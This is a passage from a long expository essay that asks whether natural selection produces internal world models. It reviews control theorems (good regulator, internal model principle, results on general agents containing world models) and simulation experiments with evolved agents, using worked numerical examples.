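The two sides also expect different tasks to matter in evolution. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, suggest that most creatures rely on simple links from stimulus to response, even for skilled behaviour such as a frog's catching of flies, and that rich models of the world came with the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. Both sides could then be right about different animals, but a frog's skill at catching flies doesn't show whether it predicts anything. To find out, researchers would need to test the frog with a change that its reflexes can't handle.

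Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, expect prediction and direct interaction to work together. They describe evolution as extending how far organisms can predict and control events, from a bacterium that follows nearby sugar to people who plan for the next century. Competition helps drive this, because an organism must adapt when its neighbours become faster or stronger. But they also say organisms solve problems by exploiting the physical properties of their bodies. They count any state that a system tends to restore as a goal, including the set point of a simple control loop, so a system can have goals in their sense without a model of its environment. Mathematicians have tried to prove which tasks require such a model.

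Even where a model would help, an organism needs time or other resources to build it. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated populations of 1,000 animals. Each animal inherited a ten-unit network that estimated food quality from a cue such as colour or smell. It could spend the start of its life sampling food and correcting the network's errors, but this left less time for eating. Learning was less likely to evolve when lives were short, or when the environment was stable enough for inherited networks to work well without it.

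Time spent learning is harder to make up in a short life. An animal that spends 20 time steps learning out of a life of 500 has to eat about 4 per cent more per step afterwards to make up for it. In a life of 50 steps, it has to eat 67 per cent more. These networks predicted the worth of food but had no information about what actions lead to, so they weren't environment models. But an animal that has to learn an environment model loses feeding time in the same way.

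Planning also takes time and energy at each decision. In the earlier example of the fork, an animal that always goes left leaves 1.5 offspring when the food is good and 0.5 when it is bad. A planner that switches to water when the food is bad leaves 1.5 and 1, minus the offspring lost to planning. If planning reduces offspring by 0.05, planners do better in the long run when the food is bad in more than about 5 per cent of generations. If it reduces them by 0.2, the threshold is about 23 per cent. An animal with an inborn rule to avoid the smell of bad food would leave more offspring than the planner in both cases, as long as the smell was reliable and the rule reduced offspring by less than planning did.

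## What the theorems prove about control and internal models

For some organisms, the burden of planning outweighs its benefits, so selection won't always favour it. Theorems about control have not shown that natural selection must produce models wherever it produces competent organisms. That would follow if, as some mathematicians have claimed, nothing could control its surroundings well without a model of them. The best-known theorem on this question proves much less than its title suggests. Newer theorems come closer to proving the claim, but they concern agents that can pursue many different goals.

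### The good regulator theorem

In their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby considered a system whose state varies and a regulator that responds to each state. The state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more evenly spread.

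Suppose half of all days are cold and half are warm. On a cold day a room is at 20 degrees with the heater on and 10 with it off. On a warm day it is at 30 degrees with the heater on and 20 with it off. A regulator that heats the room only on cold days keeps it at 20 degrees every day, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. If the regulator instead heated the room with probability one half on cold days and never on warm days, the room would be at 20 degrees on three quarters of all days and at 10 on the rest, and the entropy would be 0.81 bits.

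Conant and Ashby proved that mixing responses in this way never gives the lowest entropy if the responses lead to different outcomes. A regulator could choose at random between responses with the same outcome, but they considered this needlessly complex. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby called this correspondence between states and responses a model.

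The theorem covers only regulators without needless complexity, despite the word "every" in the paper's title. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out a more serious problem in *General agents contain world models*, which is that the regulator's response may be the same in every state. If the room stayed at 20 degrees without heating in any weather, the simplest good regulator would never turn the heater on. It would still count as a model of the weather under Conant and Ashby's definition, even though it wouldn't distinguish cold days from warm ones. The regulator in the theorem also receives the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer or predict anything.

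John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a repair to the theorem in a 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. His regulator receives only evidence about the state, such as the morning's clouds. It has to store something about this evidence before it is given its task, and then uses its memory and the task to choose a response.

A regulator that only has to decide whether to carry an umbrella might treat a 30 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of rain alike. If it may later have to judge a bet that is worth taking only when the chance exceeds 35 per cent, it must remember which of the two it was. Wentworth showed that if the possible tasks are varied enough, the regulator's memory must distinguish any two pieces of evidence that support different probabilities. If the memory also stores nothing unnecessary, its contents correspond exactly to the probabilities a Bayesian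 reasoner would assign to the system's states.

This is a much better candidate for a model than a table of responses. But it describes the system's current state, and the theorem doesn't require the regulator to learn how its actions change that state.

### An integrator and a steady draught

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a related result in control engineering, the internal model principle, for linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes.

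Suppose a steady draught would keep an unheated room 5 degrees below the desired temperature. A simple controller supplies 4 degrees of heating for each degree of error. The room settles at 1 degree too cold, which produces 4 degrees of heating. The controller can't remove the last degree of error, because without an error it would supply no heat.

An integrator can, because it adds up past errors. If u is the heating in degrees and e the remaining error, it might use this rule:

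next u = u + 0.5 e, where e = 5 − u

The heating starts at zero and goes to 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375 degrees, and the error halves each time. The heating approaches 5 degrees and stays there, because no error is left to add. The integrator then holds a number equal to the effect of the draught, although no sensor has measured the draught.

The internal model in the theorem is the integrator's rule of change. A constant disturbance keeps the same value from one step to the next, and so does an integrator that receives no error. If the draught instead cooled the room by an extra degree at every step, this integrator would always lag 2 degrees behind, and the controller would need a second integrator to keep up. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls regularly, a controller needs a component that can oscillate at the same frequency.

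Francis and Wonham proved that a controller must reproduce the disturbance's rule in this way if it removes the error by feedback and still does so when the equipment's properties change slightly. The second condition is essential. A controller with a draught gauge could supply 5 degrees of heating at once, without an integrator. But if the heater delivered 10 per cent less than expected, the room would stay half a degree too cold. An integrator would keep raising the heater's setting until the error disappeared.

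An integrator uses a prediction, since its setting is right only if the disturbance continues unchanged. But it doesn't compare the results of different actions, so it can't plan. Bacteria use integral feedback, so evolution can evidently produce internal models this small in organisms without brains.

### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Artificial life researchers, who build simulated and robotic systems that behave like living things, have produced many agents that seem to have no model, including Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's evolved agent. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reconciles these agents with Conant and Ashby's idea by defining a model differently.

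They treat the agent and its environment as two machines that change in steps. At each step the agent acts according to its internal state, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. An observer picks a "good set" of conditions, such as a room being between 19 and 25 degrees, or an animal's body being warm enough. The agent counts as a good regulator if some group of joint states of agent and environment lies inside the good set and the two never leave that group once they are in it.

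Suppose a heater warms a room by 1 degree per step, and the room cools by 1 degree per step when the heater is off. A thermostat turns the heater off when the reading reaches 24 and on when it falls to 20. Once the temperature settles into a regular cycle, the room is between 20 and 23 degrees at the start of a step with the heater on, and between 21 and 24 at the start of a step with it off. An observer can therefore treat the thermostat's "on" state as a belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. When the reading falls to 20, the thermostat switches on, and the belief the observer assigns to it changes. The new belief is true but vague, because the thermostat can't store the exact reading.

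Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator in this way, so the apparent counterexamples from artificial life do have models under this definition. The proof covers systems without randomness, and they say that extending it to random ones isn't straightforward. The models may also be trivial. For example, a heater that is permanently on, in a climate where this keeps the room comfortable, has only one internal state. The observer can therefore assign it only one belief, that conditions are within the usual range, and no sensor reading ever changes that belief.

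The observer chooses both the good set and the group of states within it, so another observer could choose differently and assign the agent different beliefs. When the agent is an organism, Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set may stand for a biologist's hypothesis about the organism's evolutionary history. They don't consider the interpretation arbitrary, because the way the agent changes has to support it.

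On this account, any animal that keeps its own body within safe limits has a model of its surroundings. In an idealised case without randomness, we could say the same of a population. Its gene frequencies would be its internal state, and the good set would contain all the conditions in which it survives. So we can't use this theorem to decide whether evolution or any of its products is model-based in the sense used in reinforcement learning, since anything that reliably persists would count as having a model.

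### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a stricter standard. They prove that we can recover an environment's transition probabilities, to within a known error, from the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent. The agent must be goal-conditioned, meaning that it can be given different goals and acts on whichever one it has.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, the agent always knows which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

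A simple goal consists of a set of desired situations and a time for reaching them, which may be now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

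Richens and colleagues allow the agent to be imperfect. They define a failure rate δ (delta) and require that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it acquired its abilities, so it could apply to an evolved organism as well as a trained network.

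### Extracting a probability by asking either-or questions

Suppose an animal that goes left at a fork finds food with probability P. To estimate P, we give the animal a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can begin with some action A, then go left at the fork ten times and find food at most k times. Or it can begin with a different action B, then go left ten times and find food more than k times.

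The animal can't affect how often it finds food, so it can only improve its chances by choosing the more likely alternative. Its first action shows which one it has chosen. We can then change k and offer the choice again from the same starting point, without letting the animal make any of the trips.

If P is 0.7, the chance of finding food at most six times in ten is 35 per cent. A perfect agent therefore chooses the second alternative when k is 6. The chance of finding food at most seven times is 62 per cent, so the agent chooses the first alternative when k is 7. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7 for P. We can recover the whole transition function by asking similar questions about every state, action and next state.

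An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point. When k is 7, the second alternative still has a 38 per cent chance of success, just over 60 per cent of the better alternative's chance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 might therefore choose it and not switch until k is 8, which would make the estimate 0.8. With more trips, the largest error an agent with the same failure rate can make is a smaller fraction of the number of trips.

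If P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, no failures and n = 51, the error is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.1. Each trip uses two steps, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result, and the signalling action adds one more, so a depth of 51 corresponds to 25 trips. When δ is 0, the bound equals the standard deviation of the proportion of successes in that many trips. For agents that rarely fail, the true error shrinks faster than this as n grows.

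An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.9, the error bound is 0.32 at a depth of 51 but only 0.03 at a depth of 5,001. Rare events are harder to recover because the bound can exceed the probability itself. With P = 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at a depth of 51 is about 0.02. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions without knowing whether a danger occurs once in a hundred visits or never.

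Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the sequences the agents could handle.

Their second theorem shows why depth matters by considering agents that are optimal for every goal they can achieve with their next action, but may fail at longer ones. Observing such an agent's behaviour can't narrow down any transition probability. An agent that wants food at the next step only needs to know which action is more likely to produce it. It will go left whether the chances are 90 per cent on the left and 60 per cent on the right, or 2 per cent and 1 per cent. An organism that responds perfectly to every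 immediate need may therefore have no recoverable model of its environment.

### Transitions hidden in a table of values

An observer who can see an agent's stored values, as well as its actions, may need far fewer goals. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study model-free learners such as Q-learners. Once such a learner's values are accurate, they match the scores from one-step lookahead:

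Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s′) + γ V(s′) )

Q-learning uses experience of the environment to find the values. In P-learning, Letcher and colleagues instead take the values and rewards as given and look for the transition probabilities that make the equation true.

At our original fork, a trained Q-learner values left at 1 and right at 0.5. If we know that food is worth 1 and water 0.5, we can infer which path leads to which. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single goal is enough for this kind of inference if the environment is finite and deterministic and no two states are worth the same to the agent. If food and water were both worth 1, we could not infer from the values which path led where.

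More goals are needed when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose going right could also lead to an empty clearing worth 0. A value of 0.5 for going right could then mean that it always leads to water, or that it leads to food or the clearing with equal probability. If the agent has also learned to seek only water, its value for going right under that goal would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. For finite environments with chance, the general theorem requires at least as many suitable goals as there are states.

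In a small grid of four connected rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered an almost perfect model using one goal when each move had a certain outcome, four when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when it could be teleported at random. They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to different positions, using four goals. They then extracted a model from this agent and trained new policies inside it. These policies could reach particular speeds almost as well as possible, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

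So "model-free" learners can contain more information about their environment than the name suggests. But our Q-learner at the fork goes left again after the food becomes worthless, even though where left leads could be inferred from its values. It chooses actions by comparing the values and never infers the transitions from them. In the robot-arm experiment, the extra abilities appeared only after the researchers had extracted the model and trained new policies in it.

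### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent could meet a rate of one half by tossing a coin between two alternatives, since it would choose the better alternative half the time, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the two chances differ enough, and the observer looks for the point at which its preference changes.

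The proof for hidden states works even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the required state and take the required action as often as it needs to. The agent only has to know which alternative is more likely to succeed, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. He notes that the result might fail if delay counted against the agent. It would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, since an agent that always sees the same thing wouldn't need to know anything about its environment.

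This extension doesn't bring the theorem much closer to biology, because an organism is worse off for every hour it wanders and can act only on what it senses. Wentworth's version deals with hidden states more naturally, because his regulator has to store evidence.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of abilities the agent needs. Many sequences satisfy each of the original questions, because an animal could find food seven times in ten in many different orders. He uses goals that only two sequences satisfy. For example, an animal might have to find food on a single trip, or else find none on several trips in a row. If P is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 34 per cent, and the chance of four is 24 per cent. A perfect agent therefore chooses three failures over a single success, but a single success over four failures, which shows that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. Longer sequences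 make the estimate more precise.

### Good models in some places and bad ones elsewhere

Even this easier condition requires a minimum level of competence across many goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They prove that no failure rate below 1 can hold at every depth for an imperfect agent. Small weaknesses can compound, so an agent that is 95 per cent as likely as the best agent to complete each stage of a task has less than half the best agent's chance of completing fourteen stages.

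The proof applies to agents that choose actions based only on the current state and the goal, with no memory of which stages they have completed. Such agents are bound to struggle with long sequences, so the problem may be less severe for agents that remember. The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which needs the failure rate to hold only up to a chosen depth.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They prove that if an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, we can recover that transition's probability accurately, whatever the agent does elsewhere. When the agent rarely fails, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n in the general bound of Richens and colleagues. But their procedure for deciding which transitions pass requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so we can use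 it to check whether an agent's behaviour matches a known part of the world, but not to discover an unknown part.

They tried this on agents that had explored a 625-cell maze at random and planned their routes using an incomplete map. The agents usually took nearly the best route when a key and a door were at transitions that had passed the test, but often got stuck in loops when a pen and some paper were at transitions that had failed. These agents had a model from the start, so the experiment can't show whether an agent without one would acquire it.

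Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent does badly, an observer can construct a false model that makes its behaviour look competent. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, sometimes crawl inland towards street lamps. A biologist could explain this by crediting them with a model in which the sea lies under the lamps, but a simple tendency to crawl towards bright light explains it just as well.

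### Applying the theorems to evolution

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain how planning and related abilities arose in nature. Some biologists attribute these abilities to unpredictable food or complex social life. Richens and colleagues think such special pressures may be unnecessary, because even simple navigation tasks require a model if an animal has to succeed on its first attempt, for example when failure would kill it.

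This conclusion seems premature, because the theorem establishes what an agent must contain if it is competent at many goals, but not why a lineage would become competent at so many. Unpredictable food or a complex social life could be the reason. Selection also depends on how well an organism does relative to its rivals, whereas the theorem's standard is set relative to the best possible agent. An animal that achieves a long sequence of goals one time in a thousand may leave more offspring than any other member of its species and still fall far below that standard.

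The search process itself fits the theorem even less well. Natural selection takes no goals as input. A drought changes which organisms leave offspring, but we can't present a population with two alternatives and see from its first action which one it chooses. An engineer can give an evolutionary algorithm a different scoring rule, and it may then produce a good controller for the new task, but it gets the missing information from the environment by running new trials during the search. The agent in the theorem must choose well from its first action, without any trials of the new goal.

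The same applies when the environment changes but the goal doesn't, which is more typical of evolution. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned which things cause which. This can require more knowledge than handling new goals. Suppose the smell and colour of a berry always change together. An animal can reach any goal in that environment without knowing whether one depends on the other. If a disease then alters only the colour, the animal needs to know whether the smell is still a reliable guide. Populations often adapt to such changes, but only through new trials, so we can't conclude that they had this knowledge beforehand.

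The theorems apply better to evolved organisms, at least to those that can pursue many goals, though many organisms can't. A specialist that eats one plant and flees from any large shadow may live successfully without handling the kind of long either-or goal that the proofs use. Richens and colleagues expect that other, simpler sets of tasks would also suffice, but nobody has shown that the ordinary needs of an animal form such a set.

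The genome's limited storage is also a good reason to expect models in organisms with very broad abilities. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals with two alternatives grows roughly as 2 to the power 2n|S||A|, where n is the depth, |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. With three states, two actions and a depth of four, that is about 280 trillion goals. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so it couldn't store a separate inborn response to each one. A model that the animal uses to work out its responses would be far smaller. The theorems don't prove that evolution must produce such a model, because some other compact rule might do as well. In a small example from Brooks's laboratory, the robot Toto, which accepted many destinations, had a map, while the simpler robots had none.

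Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose an animal goes left when it is hungry and right when it is thirsty. If we know what it needs, we can infer that left leads to food and right to water. But the animal could be using a map of the paths, or it could be following two inherited rules, one for each need. An observer would extract the same transitions in both cases, and would need a test such as outcome devaluation to tell them apart.

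## Internal models in simulated evolution

Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for environment models in simulated agents selected only for doing a task well. They can record every internal state of such an agent, disable parts of it and trace its ancestors back to the random program or network that started the lineage. This helps them tell whether the agent uses an internal map or a few inherited rules, which is hard to do with a wild animal.

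### Programs that write and read maps

In *Evolution of mapmaking*, Andre (1994) used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by altering and recombining their instructions. Most programs evolved this way reacted to their inputs and stored very little. Andre gave his programs the task of collecting gold in a small world, and divided it into phases so that a program had to use what it had stored earlier. The evolved programs stored simple representations of their world and used them to make simple plans.

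In a follow-up, *The Evolution of Agents that Build Mental Models and Create Simple Plans* (1995), Andre divided the work between two evolved programs, a map-maker and a map-user. The worlds were grids of 4, 16 or 64 squares, and the memory was a grid of the same shape. He tested the programs on only a few worlds during evolution, but some of the solutions worked generally.

A map-user that finds gold by reading the memory passes the decoding test and also uses what it decodes. But Andre supplied much of the structure. The memory had the same layout as the world, so a step to the right in one matched a step to the right in the other, and evolution didn't have to discover how places connect. A map-user also didn't need to compare routes, because it could collect all the gold by sweeping the grid row by row and stopping wherever the memory had a mark. Andre concluded that simple strategies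 tend to dominate more complex ones.

Scott Brave gave his programs more freedom in *The Evolution of Memory and Mental Models Using Genetic Programming* (1996) by not designing the form of the representation in advance. On a path-planning problem, the evolved programs gradually built a model of their world and used it to plan their next actions. By this description they pass all three tests, including the use of predictions to choose actions, though Brave had picked a problem where planning helps.

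Also in 1996, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada reported an experiment on a real wheeled robot that had no memory structured as a map. Its arena had a charging area in one corner, next to a lamp, and the robot's simulated battery soon ran out unless it reached this area. Robots earned fitness for moving fast and keeping away from walls. They earned none for charging, but a robot that recharged lived longer and so accumulated more fitness. After 240 generations, the best robots roamed the arena and returned to the charger when the battery ran low.

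The controller was a small neural network with five internal units. The activity of one unit varied in an orderly way with the robot's location and the direction it faced, so an observer could decode the robot's location from the network, although nobody had selected for this directly. Floreano and Mondada described this activity as a map that the robot used, together with its battery level, to choose its path. But the robot could see the lamp, so some of the information in the unit may have come straight from its light sensors. The experiment didn't show that the network predicted where a movement would take the robot. Floreano and Mondada had chosen the sensors, the lamp and the size of the network, and evolution set the strengths of the connections.

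### Separating memory from the senses

To deal with the problem of the lamp, we need to measure what an agent's internal states tell us about the environment beyond what its sensors already tell us. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, define such a measure and call it R, for representation. If E is the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the agent's internal state, we can write it as

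R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is our uncertainty about the environment if we know only the sensor readings. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we also know the internal state.

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a fork. A sign at the start of the path shows which, but the animal can't see the sign or the food from the fork. At the fork, its sensors therefore give no information about the food, and H(E | S) is 1 bit. If one of its brain cells is always on when the sign pointed left and off when it pointed right, the cell removes all the uncertainty, and R is 1 bit. If the cell is right only nine times in ten, the remaining uncertainty is

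−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

and R is 0.53 bits. If the cell is right half the time, R is zero.

Now suppose the animal can smell the food from the fork and the smell is perfectly reliable. H(E | S) is then zero, so R must also be zero, even if the cell still matches the food's position every time. Marstaller and colleagues wanted the measure to exclude cases like this. Their example is a camera, whose stored picture corresponds closely to the scene but contains nothing beyond what reached its sensor.

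### Catching blocks that drift sideways

Marstaller and colleagues measured R in agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. They adapted the task from one Randall Beer had given his evolved agent. The agent sat on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid and could move one square left or right at each step. Each block was two or four squares wide, and at each step it fell one square and drifted one square left or right.

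The agent had four upward-facing sensors with a gap of two squares in the middle. Five of the eight possible readings could come from a small block, a large block or no block, and no single reading showed which way a block was drifting. To succeed, the agent had to combine readings from at least two moments.

Each agent faced all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. Every success multiplied its score by 1.1, and every failure divided it by 1.1, so turning one failure into a success raised its expected number of offspring by 21 per cent. The score did not include R. The researchers did 200 runs with each of two kinds of controller, evolving a population of 100 agents for 10,000 generations in each run. One controller was a neural network with continuous values. The other, which they call a Markov brain, was a network of logic gates connecting units that were either on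 or off. Both had ten internal units.

To calculate R, they described the world by four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was small or large, and which way it was moving. They followed each successful lineage from its random ancestor to the final agent. Average R rose along with fitness for both kinds of controller, but it rose further in the Markov brains. The Markov brains also did better at the task. Of the 200 runs, 18 produced an agent that made no mistakes, while the best neural network decided correctly in 77 of the 80 trials.

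Among the final Markov brains, those with higher R tended to have higher fitness, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the final neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. In an earlier experiment with neural networks whose layout couldn't evolve, fitness increased while R stayed roughly constant, so selection can improve an agent without raising its measured representation.

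Marstaller and colleagues suspect that their neural networks had trouble forming memories. The networks may also have represented more than R measured, because the researchers reduced every continuous value to on or off before calculating R. They argue that this can't have introduced a bias, but their argument depends on dividing the values very finely, and a division into two can only lose information.

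There is good evidence that the Markov brains used their internal states. As the brains evolved, sensor readings predicted the agent's next movement less well. The internal states also carried more information about where the block had been two steps earlier than about where it was now, as we might expect if the agent needs two readings to judge the block's direction. In one perfect agent, some internal units received signals from the motors, so the network could use information about its own movements.

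So these agents pass a strict form of the decoding test, and they act on the decoded information. It is less clear whether they pass the prediction test. An agent must move to where the block will land, but a rule such as "if it is small and drifting right, move right" could get it there without predicting any of the block's positions in between. The researchers measured information about the block's present and past but not its future. They supplied the sensors, the number of units, the types of gate and the four facts used to calculate R, while the wiring and the logic evolved.

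According to Marstaller and colleagues, the capacity to represent evolved, and each agent formed its own representations while watching a block fall. No agent inherited a representation of a particular block.

### Harder tasks and more connected networks

If memory is useful because the sensors reveal too little, a task that needs more memory should lead to more elaborate internal structure. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, tested this with smaller Markov brains, which had two sensors and at most four internal units. They evolved 50 lineages for 60,000 generations on each of four versions of the block task:

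| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average success | Perfect lineages at the end | Correlation between success and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 13 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 22 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.71 |

In the first task, only a large block could activate both sensors at once, so one reading could be enough to identify its size. In the second task, the agent needed memory to identify both size and direction. In the fourth, it had to combine information from at least three steps.

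The "concepts" in the last column come from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. A concept is a unit or group of units whose current state narrows down the network's past and future states in a way that its separate parts don't. A network is integrated if dividing it into parts always changes these relationships. Integration requires feedback between units. The theory's main measure of integration is Φ (phi).

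Agents evolved more concepts in the tasks that needed more memory. In the first task, 6 of the 13 perfect agents had an integrated group of units. In the second, 16 of the 22 had one, and in the fourth, every lineage with a success rate above 90 per cent had one. Agents with poorer sensors or motors also evolved more concepts and more integration, presumably because they had to rely more on memory.

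The limit of four units probably contributed to this result. A larger network could keep several past readings without any feedback by passing each reading down a chain of separate units. Albantakis and colleagues don't rule out such a solution to the fourth task even with four units, though none of their best agents used one.

They suggest that rich environments favour brains that capture the causal structure of the world. But they calculated concepts and integration only from how the network's units affect one another, without comparing them with anything outside the network. A successful agent must have held information about the blocks in its memory, because the tasks required it. The number of concepts gives no further evidence of this, and we can't tell from it whether the agent predicted anything.

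In *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information*, Sheneman, Schossau and Hintze (2019) later found that random networks could have high values of a simpler version of Φ regardless of how well they performed. Successful agents needed a minimum amount, but the average fell during evolution. So a complicated network is not evidence of a model unless we can relate its complexity to the environment.

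The agents in this experiment had to find out what their actions did. They moved through a grid in which each square showed the direction of the next step towards a goal. Their four actions turned them left, turned them right, moved them forward or did nothing, but which action had which effect changed between trials. Selection depended on performance across all 24 possible assignments of effects to actions, so no fixed set of responses would work every time.

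After 200,000 generations, only 13 of 200 runs produced agents that reached the goal at least twice as often with learning as with learning switched off. These agents contained logic gates that made a response more likely after an internal "good" signal and less likely after a "bad" one. Sheneman and colleagues supplied the gates, but the agents had to evolve their own way of recognising whether an action had gone well.

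This looks like learning about transitions, but it could also be model-free, because the gates adjust responses by their success, much as a Q-learner adjusts its estimates. A test like outcome devaluation could distinguish the two. After training, the researchers could reverse the signs so that they pointed away from the goal, inform the agent of this without letting it move, and see whether it changed its responses immediately.

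### A predictor that nobody trained to predict

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) asked whether a component rewarded only for success at a task would learn to predict if prediction helped. They point out that brains arose through selection for survival, without any training that rewarded accurate predictions.

Their agent consisted of two neural networks, a policy that chose actions and a model that took an observation and an action and generated an artificial observation for the next step. At each step, the policy received the real observation with probability p and the artificial one otherwise, with no indication of which it was. The model then used that same observation to generate the next one, so its errors could accumulate until the next real observation.

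The reward always came from the real environment, and nothing in the training compared the artificial observations with the real ones. Freeman and colleagues trained both networks together with a population-based version of REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. They note its connections to evolution strategies, though it isn't a genetic algorithm. Like selection, it evaluated the model network only by how well the whole agent did.

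In the main task, the agent had to push a cart back and forth along a track until a pole hanging from it swung up, and then keep the pole balanced. With p at 10 per cent, the agent saw one real frame in ten on average, and after any real frame there was a 12 per cent chance that the next twenty would all be artificial. Agents could still solve the task at this setting, and at 5 per cent they solved it about half the time.

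To find out what the model network had learned, the researchers trained a new policy entirely inside it and tested the policy on the real cart. The best policies came from models that had developed with real observations about 3 to 5 per cent of the time. The most successful could swing up the real pole and balance it briefly before it fell. Models that had developed with frequent real observations were useless for training, because the original agent had been able to do without them.

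The researchers also trained ordinary models of the same size (120 units) to predict the next observation. To their surprise, some models that had developed without this training were better for training new policies. The advantage disappeared when they made the ordinary model ten times as wide.

The predictions were accurate where the agent needed them. In one model, the pole came to rest at an angle instead of upright, which is physically wrong. This error did little harm because an agent balancing a nearly upright pole can correct itself with an occasional real observation. The model was more accurate for swinging the pole up, which is harder and depends more on what happens between observations.

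A policy can work outside its model even if the model is inaccurate. Freeman and colleagues show this with an easier task, in which the pole starts nearly upright and the agent only has to keep it there. If we pick random numbers for the equations that describe the pole and calculate how to balance this imaginary pole, the same rule often balances the real one, because many different poles need roughly the same corrections. The swing-up task is a stronger test because no simple linear rule solves it.

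In a second experiment, an agent collected apples and avoided fires on a grid. When the agent moves right, everything in its view should shift one square to the left, and a new column should appear. One of the model networks that Freeman and colleagues examined reliably predicted such shifts when the agent moved down or right, but not when it moved up or left. The agent could still find apples because it didn't need to use all four directions.

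A convolutional network, which applies the same small calculation at every position, did better than a fully connected one, despite having 1,201 adjustable numbers to the other's 10,650. The shift is the same everywhere on the grid, so the convolutional design made it easier to discover. The fully connected networks did almost as well at the task, but their output had no recognisable relation to the next observation. Their policies had apparently learned to use this output as a kind of internal memory. An agent can therefore depend on a component that has the position and inputs of an environment model but doesn't predict the environment.

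In a car-racing game, agents still drove adequately when they saw only 30 per cent of the real frames. Their models predicted small changes in the car's position and some upcoming bends. After a long run without real frames, one model predicted a bend that wasn't there, until the next real frame corrected it.

These experiments are the clearest evidence here that selection for success can produce an environment model. The best model networks pass the prediction test, though imperfectly, because they predict how observations change in response to an action. The policies react to a prediction as if it were the current observation. The agents don't plan, because they don't use the model to compare several actions before choosing one. The designers also gave the model its own network, which takes an observation and an action as inputs and outputs an observation, so selection determined only what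 this network computed.

### An evolved driver with room for a world model

In *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, Risi and Stanley (2019) evolved a much larger agent for the same racing game, using a layout that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had introduced a year earlier. An encoder compresses each image of the road into 32 numbers. A memory network with 256 internal units receives these numbers and the last action. A simple controller uses the 32 numbers and the memory network's internal activity to steer, accelerate and brake.

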